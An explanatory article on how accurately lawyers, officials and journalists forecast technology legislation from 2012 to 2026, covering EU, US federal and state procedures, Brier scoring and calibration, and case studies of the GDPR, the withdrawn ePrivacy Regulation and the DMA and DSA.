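# How accurate forecasts of technology legislation have been, 2012–2026

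## Legislative stages and how a forecast is scored

A legislative forecast is a prediction of whether a legislature will adopt a proposed law and when that law will start to apply. People have made many such forecasts about technology law since 2012, when the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ministers announce timetables, law firms tell clients when to be ready, journalists report that a vote is near, and volunteer forecasters post probabilities online. Traders on prediction markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a bill becoming law, so observers read a contract's price as a probability. Companies spend money based on forecast dates, sometimes preparing for a law that arrives late, in another form, or not at all.

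Checking such a forecast against events takes some care, mostly because "the law passed" can refer to half a dozen different days.

### An EU regulation

Under the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), the EU's standard route, the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each work out their own version. In Parliament, a committee usually drafts the position. Once both sides have a mandate, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues, which are closed negotiations on a single text. Most files go through trilogues, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* reports that 118 of 415 were concluded without one in the 2019–2024 term, largely because of urgent crisis measures.

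A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement, which does not yet change the law, although newspapers tend to report that the EU has "passed" one. Ambassadors of the member states must still endorse the deal, and sometimes they refuse. The European Parliament's activity report on the term, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, describes the number of such cases as worrying. Negotiators reached a deal on working conditions for platform workers on 12 December 2023 but failed to find a majority for it in the Council. They struck a new one in February 2024 and got it confirmed only in March. The ambassadors also turned down two agreements on a 2016 proposal on coordinating social security, one in 2019 and another in 2021, and the proposal was still pending when the term ended.

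If the deal holds, lawyer-linguists check the text and its translations into the other official languages, which can take months. Parliament and the Council each hold a formal vote, their presidents sign the act, and the Official Journal publishes it. The act enters into force, meaning it legally exists, on the twentieth day after publication unless the text names another date. Its duties often begin much later, on the date of application, which for the GDPR was two years after entry into force.

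### A federal bill in the United States

After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it normally goes to a committee, where most bills stop. The committee's chair chooses which bills to take up, and those few go to a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders control what reaches the floor and can pass a bill with a simple majority. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can stall a bill by talking or threatening to. Ending debate then takes cloture, a vote that usually needs 60 of the 100 senators.

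Both chambers must then agree to identical text before a bill goes to the president, who has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. A bill that passes the House may get no action in the Senate or come back changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls the path "rarely predictable" and notes that many bills skip or reorder the textbook stages.

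S. 474, a law on reporting online child sexual exploitation, shows how far apart a bill's stages can be. According to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), the Senate passed it on 14 December 2023, the House passed it on 29 April 2024, and the president approved it on 7 May. The gap between the second chamber's vote and the president's approval can be longer, because the president's ten days start only when the bill arrives. A bill setting up a national project on Parkinson's disease cleared its second chamber on 23 May 2024 and became law 40 days later. The Congressional Research Service has a separate guide to this lag, *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval*.

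Each Congress lasts two years, and any unfinished bill expires when it ends. Sponsors can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but it must go through every stage again. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, but the last law in the National Archives' *118th Congress* list is dated 6 January. A forecasting contract on whether that bill would "become law by the end of the Congress" could have settled either way, depending on its wording.

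### A state bill

State legislatures roughly follow the federal pattern, with committees, two chambers (in every state but Nebraska) and a governor who signs or vetoes bills, but their calendars differ. Many meet for only a few months and set deadlines for introducing bills and for getting them out of their first chamber. *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, a guide from the lobbying firm MultiState, lists 23 states that let a bill carry over from one year's session to the next. In the other 27, a bill that has not passed by adjournment dies.

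That makes state forecasts easier to date than federal ones, although the deadlines can move. In January 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) listed 25 April as the end of Arizona's session. The August update gave the actual date as 13 June, after legislators extended the deadline. Arkansas finished eight days early. Some bills may still await the governor's decision after adjournment. California's governor has about a month after the session closes to act on the last bills, and a new law there typically takes effect the following January.

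### Targets, dates and probabilities

An official target is a date that a government, legislature or sponsor announces for a legislative step. It may be more a goal than a prediction. A minister who promises a deal by December is partly trying to bring the deal about, so missing the date does not prove that the minister misjudged the odds. A date forecast states when a step will happen. A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a step happens by a stated date. The date matters as much as the percentage, because a bill might have a 5% chance of becoming law by Christmas and a 40% chance within two years.

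The signed error of a date forecast is the actual date minus the forecast date, in months, so a positive error means the event happened later than forecast. If a lawyer writes that a regulation will enter into force in March 2030 and it does so in August, the signed error is +5. If it had done so in January, the error would be −2.

A forecast's score is useful only if the event being scored is well chosen, and the EU's migration and asylum pact shows how much that choice can change the score. Suppose a commentator had predicted that the pact would "pass" in December 2023.

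| What "passed" refers to | When it happened | Signed error in months |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional agreement | December 2023 | 0 |
| Parliament's vote | April 2024 | +4 |
| Council's adoption | May 2024 | +5 |
| Entry into force | June 2024 | +6 |
| Date of application, most rules | June 2026 | about +30 |

The same forecast is exactly right or two and a half years off, depending on which event counts. Forecasting sites and markets deal with this by publishing resolution criteria, which specify the event that settles the question. Lawyers and journalists seldom do, so anyone scoring their forecasts later has to decide what they meant. The pact also had an official target, a roadmap drawn up by Parliament and the Council presidencies to adopt it before the European elections of June 2024. The Council's vote on 14 May met that target about three weeks early.

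The average of signed errors shows whether forecasts tend to be early or late, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If one law comes six months later than forecast and another six months earlier, the average error is zero. Measuring accuracy requires averaging the size of the errors without their signs. How good a forecast is also depends on when it was made. Missing by three months is poor in the week of the final vote but very good when the proposal has just been published.

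A more basic limit is that a signed error requires an actual date, and a law that never passes has none. While the bill is pending, the forecast is known only to be off by at least a certain number of months. Once the bill is dead, the error can't be measured in months. Excluding these cases would be worse, because the sample would include only laws that passed, and a pundit who predicted ten laws and got three would be judged only on those three. Whether a law passes is a yes-or-no question, so the natural forecast is a probability.

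### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law by December scores 0.7² = 0.49 if the bill fails and 0.3² = 0.09 if it becomes law. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. A flat statement that a bill "will pass this year", if taken literally as 100%, gets the worst possible score, 1, if the bill dies.

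Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated chance and the true chance, plus a term that does not depend on the forecaster. Overstating or understating the chance therefore worsens the score on average. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.37.

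Because of this formula, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Fewer than one in fifty federal bills becomes law, so a forecaster who gave every bill a 0% chance would average under 0.02, an excellent score that takes no skill. The fair test is whether a forecaster beats the base rate on the same questions. The base rate is how often, or how fast, comparable past bills became law.

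Calibration is the match between stated chances and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to twenty different legislative steps, about fourteen should happen. If only eight do, the forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster who quotes the base rate for every bill is well calibrated but gives no help in telling bills apart. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. With ten forecasts at 70%, anything from five to nine hits would be normal, and ten forecasts about the same bill provide little more evidence than one. Few people have made dozens of separate probability forecasts about technology laws, which limits what anyone can conclude about a single lawyer or columnist. Statistical models can produce forecasts in large numbers. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) describes one that estimates a bill's chance of enactment from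 the earliest version of its text and facts about its sponsor.

### How often, and how fast, proposals become law

In the EU, the main question is usually when a proposal will become law. The European Parliament counted 415 signed acts and 43 proposals withdrawn by the Commission during the 2019–2024 term, so about nine in ten of the files that concluded became law. This share excludes files still stalled, such as the social security proposal.

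How long a file takes depends on the reading at which it closes. In 86% of cases, Parliament and the Council agreed before Parliament's first-reading vote, so each needed to vote only once. These files took an average of 17 months from proposal to signature. The other 60 files closed at what EU officials call an early second reading, in which negotiators reach a deal after Parliament has voted its position, and Parliament must then approve the Council's version. These took an average of 39 months. The averages were similar in the previous term, 2014–2019, at 18 and 39 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

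Neither figure transfers directly to a technology law. The 17-month figure includes emergency measures on Brexit, the pandemic and Ukraine, which went through an urgent procedure in 1.7 months on average. Without them, first-reading files took 20 months and all files together took 24. The 39-month average comes almost entirely from budget programmes that the Commission proposed in 2018 and the 2019 elections then interrupted, so it mostly measures the delay caused by an election. Both figures count only the time up to signature, so a forecaster predicting the date of application has to add the transition period.

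Mid-term averages also understate how long files take, because they count only finished files and the slow ones are still in progress. Six months before the term ended, the first-reading average was 15 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). By the end it was 17. Anyone who takes a mid-term average as the normal pace will tend to predict dates that are too early.

In Congress the question is mostly whether. Members of the 118th Congress introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, going by the yearly tables in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and its successor for 2024. The National Archives lists 34 public laws from the first session and 240 from the second. That makes 274, or 1.7%. (The 2023 table has a summary line that implies 63 enactments, although the same document lists only 34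 laws; the Archives' count is the safer one.)

Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported, using data from the public affairs firm Quorum, that the 118th Congress produced fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s. But the share of measures that become law would be low with any plausible number of enactments. Legis1, which tracks Congress, counts 504 laws for 2003–2004, which would have been only 3% of the measures introduced in 2023 and 2024. The current Congress had enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, by late June 2026.

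A forecast's score also depends on which laws are counted. Of the 44 bills signed between January and July 2024, 11 only named a post office, clinic or federal building. The Pew Research Center classed only 69% of the laws of 2017–2018 as substantive. Howerter (2024) pointed out in *2023 congressional recap* that enactment totals also omit bills that became law inside other bills. This is a common route for technology provisions. H.R. 815 went to the House Veterans' Affairs Committee in February 2023 and became, in April 2024, an emergency spending act that also required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A forecaster who tracked only the original TikTok bill's number would have recorded a failure.

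Those 44 laws took a median of 351 days from introduction to signature, ranging from two days, for stopgap funding, to 544. The median for the whole Congress is probably longer, because 196 of its 274 laws date from September 2024 or later. U.S. Senate statistics show that every Congress from 2005 on enacted more public laws in its second year than in its first, with 73 in 2013 and 224 in 2014, for example. Federal bills that pass are most likely to do so in the closing weeks of a Congress, when a short delay can also cause a bill to fail.

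States fall between the two, and they vary widely. The Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary* (2024) reports that 1,192 bills were introduced in the 2024 session and 334 were enacted, or 28%. Texas Policy Research counted 8,046 bills filed in Texas in 2023 and 1,246 passed, or 15%. The governor vetoed 77 of the bills that passed. Conduit Street's *State Legislative Trends* (2024), from an association of Maryland counties, put Minnesota at 0.37% by the middle of 2024 and Arkansas at 98%. The Arkansas figure is so high mostly because the state's even-year sessions deal with little besides the budget.

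Fifty-state enactment rates come from commercial trackers, and they disagree. OBrien (2024), writing for the tracking service BillTrack50, estimated that 85% of state bills fail each session. FiscalNote (2024) reported an average enactment rate of 26%, which may weight small and large legislatures equally. Quorum's *2024 State Legislative Trends Report* (2024) counted 14,088 enactments by August 2024, which is 18% of the 76,756 bills introduced that year but only 10% if bills carried over from the year before are included in the total. For AI bills specifically, American City & County's *State legislatures ‘ramped up activity’ in first half of 2024, report finds* (2024) gave Quorum's tally as 69 signed out of more than 445, around 15%, with some sessions still running. If nothing else is known about a state bill, 10 to 25% seems a fair starting estimate of its chance of enactment.

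The timing of votes on state bills follows the session calendar. The software company Plural found that California bills between 2007 and 2022 took an average of 32 to 33 weeks to go from introduction to a passage vote, with little change between sessions. At that pace, a bill introduced in mid-January would get its vote around the end of August, as the session closes.

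## The GDPR and the ePrivacy Regulation, 2012–2025

The European Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012 to replace a 1995 EU directive. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 15 December 2015, Parliament and the Council adopted the text in April 2016, and companies had to comply from 25 May 2018. The agreement came 47 months after the proposal, adoption after 51 and application after 76. The process was slow even compared with the 39-month average for files that closed at an early second reading. Lawyers, officials and trade journalists forecast these dates throughout, and until the summer of 2015 almost every date they named was too early.

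### Estimates from January 2012

The Commission set a two-year timetable for adopting the GDPR. Mulloch (2012) reported it in *EU data privacy laws face big shake up*, written for the law firm Osborne Clarke, and warned that the proposal could take three or four years to become law. The GDPR was adopted in April 2016, 27 months after the Commission's target. Mulloch's range, January 2015 to January 2016, was 3 to 15 months too early, and its later end was closer to the adoption date than any target Commission officials set in the next two years.

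Other lawyers gave only an earliest date. Hunton Privacy Blog's *European Commission publishes data protection law reform package* (2012) predicted that the procedure would take "at least two years". Hogan Lovells' *European Commission Releases Official Draft of Groundbreaking Data Protection Regulation* predicted that the law would probably not be in force before 2014. Both forecasts were correct but gave companies little help in deciding when to budget for compliance. A German law note on Mondaq was more specific, predicting that approval would probably come in 2013 or 2014 and that duties would start in 2015 or 2016 at the earliest.

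### Adoption "by next year"

The official dates came mostly from Viviane Reding, the EU justice commissioner, and several came out around Data Protection Day, 28 January. In a January 2013 statement reproduced by MediaLaws (2013), she said she was working "very hard" to have the reform on the statute book by the next Data Protection Day. The reform also missed that target by 27 months.

Ireland, which then held the Council's rotating six-month presidency, hoped for a first political agreement by the end of June 2013, according to *Council rewrites draft regulation*, a press report in the files of the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget). Agence Europe's *Ministers pour cold water on Irish data protection ambitions* (2013) reported that most justice ministers rejected the Irish compromises at their meeting on 6 June. Governments took two more years to agree on a common position.

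Lawyers had already begun to doubt the official date. In April 2013 Osborne Clarke (2013) told marketers that adoption by the end of the year looked unlikely, because members of Parliament had tabled more than 3,000 amendments and the lead committee had moved its vote from April to late May. The firm relayed a "more realistic" date of mid-March 2014 for adoption, with the law in force in spring 2016. Those dates proved about two years too early, and the committee did not vote until 21 October 2013.

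That vote revived hopes of finishing before the European elections of May 2014. *Even More Radical Changes to EU Data Protection Regime May Be Delayed* (Horne, 2013) described adoption by then as "widely expected", but already told clients that it might not happen.

### The argument over "by 2015"

The reason was a summit of the EU's national leaders on 24 and 25 October 2013. The leaders meet as the European Council, which is separate from the Council of ministers that votes on laws. Decision Marketing's *Confusion reigns over EU data laws* reported that early drafts of the leaders' conclusions called for the reform to be complete by "spring 2014", and a later draft "during 2014". In the final text, the European Council (2013) called timely adoption "essential for the completion of the Digital Single Market by 2015".

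Read literally, the 2015 deadline is for the Digital Single Market, the EU's plan to remove national barriers to online trade, and not for the GDPR, although the GDPR presumably had to come first. In the preceding paragraph, legislators are asked to finish other proposals, including one on electronic invoicing, "by the end of the legislative period", which meant spring 2014. Those proposals do not include the one on data protection.

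People read the phrase in at least five ways:

- François Hollande, the French president, took it to mean the beginning of 2015.
- Reding insisted that the law would still pass before the May 2014 elections.
- A Commission spokesman, Ryan Heath, expected Parliament to vote before the elections and the three institutions to finish in the rest of 2014, as CMO's *Data protection essential to digital economy, say EU leaders* reported.
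- Several law firms told clients that leaders had postponed adoption to 2015. Out-Law's *Data protection reforms delayed* has this reading, and a second newsletter from Osborne Clarke (2013) misquoted the conclusions as "by early 2015".
- The public affairs firm FleishmanHillard, in FleishmanHillard's *Who said Brussels is boring?*, concluded that the leaders had removed the deadline entirely.

The last reading fits the wording best, and it fits the statement by David Cameron, the British prime minister, to the press that he had "made sure there was no false deadline" for the law. The Commission nonetheless kept treating the sentence as a commitment. According to a memo that Infosecurity Magazine quoted in March 2014, the leaders had promised adoption "in any event before 2015".

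Adoption came in April 2016, 23 months later than in Reding's version, 16 months later than in Heath's and 15 months later than in Hollande's. Anyone who took the phrase to mean "some time in 2015" was right about the provisional agreement and four months early on adoption. The most sceptical lawyers did best. Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington, called even 2015 "rather ambitious". *Are Data Protection Changes Delayed?*, from the cookie compliance site Cookie Law, relayed unnamed insiders' opposite view that passage before May 2014 was still more likely than not. The regulation did not pass by then, so any forecast that gave this more than a 50% chance scores worse than a coin toss.

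### The end-2014 target

By January 2014 Reding had given up on finishing before the elections and had agreed a new roadmap with Parliament's negotiators and the Greek and Italian presidencies. It required governments to settle their position by the end of June and all three institutions to finish by the end of the year, according to Hogan Lovells' *Commissioner's Roadmap for Conclusion of EU Data Protection Reform Package Announced* (2014). Few people outside the Commission treated these dates as firm. In Agence Europe's *Personal data* (2014), a Council source said the programme "remains indicative", and in National Law Review's *New Timeline for Adoption of Definitive EU Data Protection Regulation* (2014), a lawyer at Mintz called it "more of an aspirational date".

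The 1995 directive was a better guide to when the GDPR would be adopted than Reding's own target. According to Decision Marketing's *Reding* (2014), she pointed out that the directive had taken five years, so finishing the GDPR by the end of 2014 would be a "good result". Five years from the GDPR proposal is January 2017, nine months after the actual adoption, while her target was 16 months too early. One earlier law is thin evidence, and the match may be luck. But setting aside the record of similar cases in favour of a plan is the mistake that psychologists call the planning fallacy.

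De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek's *New European Privacy Regulation Unlikely To Be Adopted In 2014*, dated 17 March 2014, forecast that the legislative process would end in early 2015 and that the regulation's obligations would apply from early 2017. The Dutch firm was right that the regulation would not be adopted in 2014, but its own dates were more than a year early. Like other lawyers, it also expected Parliament's full vote in mid-April, but Parliament had already voted on 12 March, one of the few GDPR steps to come sooner than forecast.

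Two other estimates were less hopeful. *General Data Protection Regulation delayed* (Obermayr, 2014), a written question to the Commission from an Austrian member of the European Parliament, cited the German magazine *Computerwoche*'s estimate that the regulation would be adopted in mid-2015 at the earliest. *Data protection package delayed after the Euro elections* (EDRi, 2014) reported that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, Poland's data protection regulator, had told a conference that the worst case was 2020.

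### Why it took so long

Parliament reached a position on the GDPR 26 months after it was proposed, while the governments took 41 months. Most of the error in the forecasts comes from the governments' timing, because the January 2014 roadmap assumed that ministers would agree by June 2014, but they did not agree until June 2015.

The 3,000 amendments caused the delay in Parliament in 2013. In the Council, the worst dispute was over the "one-stop shop", a rule under which a company operating in several EU countries would answer mainly to the regulator where it had its main establishment. Companies wanted the rule, and ministers backed the idea in October 2013, but by December, after the Council's own lawyers had issued an opinion against it, ministers could not agree on it. It was still listed as an open question in June 2015.

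Some governments also wanted more time. Van Eecke and Marshall (2013), lawyers at DLA Piper, listed the UK, the Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Germany, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary as content with a later date, and France, Poland, Spain and Italy as opposed to one. Their reasons differed. The British government put the net cost to the UK at £100 million to £360 million a year, while the Commission forecast savings of €2.3 billion a year across the EU. Germany feared that the regulation would weaken its own, stricter rules. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the UK, Denmark, Hungary and Slovenia hoped to turn the regulation into a directive, which each country would write into its own law.

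The 2014 elections then interrupted the institutions' work in turn. Inside Privacy reported in October 2013 that Parliament would hold its last session before the elections in April 2014 and reconvene in July, and that a new Commission would take office in November. Ní Loideain, a Cambridge doctoral researcher, reviewed most of these obstacles in December 2013 and judged agreement "increasingly unlikely" before the elections but still possible before 2015.

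The causes of the delay were public knowledge by the end of 2013, but the forecasters underestimated how long it would be. De Brauw listed the Council's lack of a position, the countries that wanted a directive and Germany's objections, but added only a few weeks to the official date.

### 2015 and the deal

In January 2015 two new commissioners, Andrus Ansip and Věra Jourová, issued a joint statement on the reform, and Get Safe Online (2015) reported that the law would come into force "later this year". Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who led Parliament's work on the law, warned that it could slip to at least 2016 and blamed Germany, France and the UK, according to *Albrecht warns GDPR could be delayed a year*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association. Ring reported the same warning and gave the end of 2015 as the official date for completing the law. Negotiators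 reached a political deal by that date, but the law was adopted and entered into force in 2016, as Albrecht had warned it could.

EU governments agreed their position on 15 June 2015, and the forecasts improved at once. Two weeks earlier, the largest group in Parliament had issued a timetable that scheduled trilogues month by month and ended in December, as summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2015). Proust, a lawyer at Fieldfisher, called this "quite ambitious" in *EU Council of Ministers Adopts General Data Protection Regulation* (2015), since the summer break was coming and the hardest points were open. IAPP's European managing director counted only three working months, from 15 September to 15 December, but expected Luxembourg's presidency to push hard (IAPP, 2015). Inside Privacy's *EU GDPR first day of trilogue* (2015) noted that the negotiators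 themselves called the goal ambitious.

The negotiators reached the deal on 15 December, so the forecast's signed error was zero. A later version of the timetable, the EPP Group's *Data protection reform timetable* (2015), lists 15 December as the final session, but it is dated 10 November, so the group may have added that session when talks were already well under way. By this stage, three small teams had fixed meetings and a fixed list of chapters. Albrecht also said that the three texts were closer to one another than he had expected.

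Forecasts still contained small errors after the deal. WilmerHale's *European Union Reaches Agreement on Data Protection Law Reform* (2015) predicted that Parliament and the Council would approve the text "in the coming weeks" and that the law would take effect in the first quarter of 2018. The Commission, in a text on EUbusiness, expected formal adoption at the beginning of 2016. Both forecasts of adoption allowed too little time for the legal and linguistic check, and the law was adopted in April 2016. The Council of the EU's *EU data protection reform* (2015) correctly predicted that the law would start to apply in "spring 2018", but called this the date on which it would "enter into force". Strictly, the GDPR entered into force in May 2016.

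### Whose forecasts were nearer

The table lists the main forecasts in order. "Months ahead" is the number of months between the day someone made the forecast and the date they predicted.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Date named | Months ahead | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2012 | Commission | Adoption | Jan 2014 | 24 | +27 |
| Jan 2012 | Mulloch | Adoption | Jan 2015 to Jan 2016 | 36 to 48 | +3 to +15 |
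| Jan 2013 | Reding | Adoption | Jan 2014 | 12 | +27 |
| Apr 2013 | Osborne Clarke | Adoption | Mar 2014 | 11 | +25 |
| Oct 2013 | Reding | Adoption | May 2014 | 7 | +23 |
| Oct 2013 | Hollande | Adoption | Jan 2015 | 15 | +15 |
| Jan 2014 | Reding | Adoption | Dec 2014 | 11 | +16 |
| Mar 2014 | De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek | Adoption | Jan to Mar 2015 | 10 to 12 | +13 to +15 |
| Jan 2015 | Commissioners, as Get Safe Online reported | Entry into force | Dec 2015 | 11 | +5 |
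| Jun 2015 | Parliament group's timetable | Provisional agreement | Dec 2015 | 6 | 0 |
| Dec 2015 | WilmerHale | Application | Jan to Mar 2018 | 25 to 27 | +2 to +4 |
| Dec 2015 | Council of the EU | Application | Spring 2018 | 27 to 29 | 0 |

For part of the period, the official date for adopting the GDPR kept moving back and stayed about a year away. In January 2013, 2014 and 2015 it was 12, 11 and 11 months away, while adoption was actually 39, 27 and 15 months away. The pattern isn't perfect, since the Commission's first target had been 24 months away and Reding's date of October 2013 only seven. Still, someone who noticed in early 2014 that the official date was again about a year away would have had good reason to discount it. The date stopped moving back when the governments agreed their position.

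Outside lawyers' forecasts were generally closer than officials' until 2015, but after Mulloch's first estimate the advantage was small. Osborne Clarke's forecast of April 2013 was three months closer than the official hope of end-2013, and De Brauw's was one to three months closer than Reding's. Both firms seem to have started from the official target and added a little. Once trilogues began, the officials were right, despite some lawyers' doubts. These forecasts all concern one law, and the forecasters were reading each other's newsletters, so they amount to a single case.

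### The ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation, a companion to the GDPR that would replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications. It would cover cookies and marketing messages, and extend telecoms privacy rules to services such as WhatsApp and Skype. The European Commission's *Commission proposes high level of privacy rules for all electronic communications* called for adoption by 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and the draft regulation was to apply from the same day. That left 16 months from proposal to application, compared with 76 for the GDPR. *European Commission publishes proposed text for new e-Privacy regulation* (IPWatchdog, 2017), a lawyers' alert, described the timeline as "ambitious" and, unusually, introduced the regulation with the words "if adopted".

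Parliament's committee had its position by October 2017, but the governments did not agree theirs, and the forecasts began to move:

- After a German ministry official said that trilogues would not begin until autumn 2018, Alston & Bird inferred a final text in late 2018 or 2019 and entry into force perhaps in 2020.
- The law firm CMS chose a firm headline, CMS's *New EU ePrivacy Regulation to come into force in 2019*, and wrote that the regulation "should be adopted sometime in early 2019".
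- In September 2018 Reed Smith's *ePrivacy Regulation will likely not apply before 2021* (2018) worked out that trilogues would not start before the May 2019 elections or end before the close of that year. Adding a 24-month grace period, the firm arrived at application no earlier than the end of 2021.
- That autumn, the lawyers' society behind SCL's *Where is the ePrivacy Regulation?* (2018) thought it "most unlikely" that the law would take effect before 2020. A marketing trade body, in DMA's *ePrivacy*, also named 2020.
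- In December 2018 the German firm Heuking (2018) told readers to expect it "in 2019 at the earliest".

Each of these forecasts concerned the law's timing and assumed that it would pass. Reed Smith's is the most telling, because the firm wrote in the same paragraph that it could see no "real political momentum". That was evidence about whether the law would pass at all, but the firm used it only to push the date back. Forecasters could have stated conditions, as Freshfields' *Where are the EU's ePrivacy reforms* did. It predicted that the regulation would apply from late 2020 if the institutions finished before the May 2019 elections, which they did not.

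The warnings grew stronger. Finland's presidency produced ten drafts in the second half of 2019, but the last still lacked enough support, and the file went "back to the drawing board" (Osborne Clarke, 2019). The governments agreed a position in February 2021, 49 months after the proposal. On the GDPR, a deal had followed six months after the governments agreed their position. This time the trilogues failed because Parliament and the governments were too far apart, according to BfDI, the German federal data protection regulator. *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (Foo, Reuters, 2025) traced the deadlock to disagreements between countries over cookies and provisions for detecting child abuse material. EDRi's *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025) blamed industry lobbying as well as governments.

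On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. It said there was "no foreseeable agreement" and that newer laws had left the text outdated, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025). The commissioners approved the withdrawal on 16 July, and the notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (European Commission, 2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October.

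CMS's forecast that the ePrivacy Regulation would take effect in early 2019 was already about six years off when the Commission abandoned the proposal. The forecast's final error cannot be calculated because the regulation will never take effect. Reed Smith, SCL and Heuking were literally correct that it would not take effect before 2020, but their readers may still have spent money preparing for it.

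In 2017 it was reasonable to expect the ePrivacy Regulation to pass, since about nine in ten EU files that reach a conclusion become law and the GDPR had just survived a long stall of its own. This evidence supported a forecast of 90% rather than certainty, and that forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.81 when the proposal failed. A forecaster who cut the figure to 60% after the Finnish presidency's failure in 2019 would have scored 0.36 on the later forecast.

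## EU platform and crypto laws and the UK Online Safety Act, 2019–2024

Laws that move quickly are a fairer test of forecasts than the GDPR and the ePrivacy Regulation, which moved so slowly that almost any confident forecast would have looked early. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 15 December 2020. The DMA sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, and the DSA governs how online services handle illegal content. Negotiators reached provisional agreement on the DMA on 24 March 2022 and on the DSA on 23 April 2022. Forecasts from the day of the proposal were roughly right or a few months too late, but most forecasts of when the duties would start to apply were still too early.

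### Forecasts from December 2020

Journalists and consultants expected the DSA and DMA to take longer than they did. Axios' *Europe triples down on tough rules for tech* (2020) reported that neither was likely to become law until "2023 or so", and PYMNTS's *EU Reveals Details Of Their Digital Services Act* cited Politico's estimate of 2023 at the earliest. *New European Proposals to Regulate Big Tech*, a briefing by the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, ruled out adoption before 2023. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, governments gave final approval to the DMA on 18 July 2022 and to the DSA on 4 October. The consultancy's earliest date was more than five months too late for the DMA and almost three months too late for the DSA. Axios was closer, since both laws entered into force in November 2022.

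Law firms did better. Clifford Chance's *The EU's Proposals for Far-Reaching Regulation of the Digital Sector* (2020) predicted that adoption would take at least 18 to 24 months. The DMA took 19 months and the DSA almost 22. Steptoe's *European Commission Unveils Ambitious and Far-Reaching Legislative Proposals* predicted "up to two years", which was also right. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of competition, said the DSA would take a year and a half "at best", according to Albright Stonebridge Group. That pointed to June 2022, four months before the DSA was adopted. She also expected the DMA to take longer than the DSA, but it was adopted first.

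A forecast based only on the 18-month average for first-reading files in the 2014–2019 term would have been about as accurate as the lawyers' forecasts. It would have predicted signature in June 2022. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the DMA that September and the DSA in October, three and four months later than predicted.

Forecasts of when the laws would apply were less accurate. Clifford Chance expected application three to six months after adoption, and Vestager expected it after six. The DMA began to apply more than nine months after its adoption, and the DSA 16 months after. Part of the gap arose because transition periods run from entry into force, which came weeks or months after the final vote. The rest came from the negotiations, in which legislators gave most online services 15 months to prepare for the DSA.

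### The French presidency's deadlines

By September 2021, Vestager hoped for a deal in spring 2022 and for both laws to enter into force on 1 January 2023, according to Table.Media's *Vestager hopes for agreement on DMA and DSA in early spring* (2021). The deals came that spring, and the laws entered into force two months before her date. If she meant the date from which companies would have to comply, her date was four months too early for the DMA and 13 months too early for the DSA.

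Euractiv's *France to prioritise digital regulation, tech sovereignty during EU Council presidency* (2021) reported that President Emmanuel Macron wanted the DMA and the DSA completed during France's six-month Council presidency, which was to begin in January 2022. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, argued for moving quickly because American companies would have less time to lobby. In November 2021, Agence Europe's *Complicated inter-institutional negotiations ahead over DMA-DSA* cited several sources who expected complex talks, partly because members of the European Parliament wanted the DSA to cover dangerous products, targeted advertising and online anonymity.

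EU governments agreed their positions on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act on 25 November 2021, and Parliament adopted its position on the DMA on 15 December. Clifford Chance's *Digital Markets Act* (2021) described the consensus as "remarkable" and correctly forecast a deal in the first half of 2022. It also said that the DMA could apply before the end of 2022 and that gatekeepers would have to comply in the first half of 2023. At the time, Parliament wanted the law to apply two months after entry into force, but the final text kept the six months the Commission had proposed. The DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, more than eight months later than forecast.

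In *The DMA and the EU's French Presidency*, Portuese (2021) expected the DMA to be adopted in early 2022, under the French presidency. Parliament voted on it on 5 July and the Council approved it on 18 July, after the presidency had passed to the Czech Republic. Whether Macron met his goal of "completing" the laws likewise depends on which stage counts. He met it if a deal is enough, but if the final vote is required, he missed it by one month on the DMA and four on the DSA.

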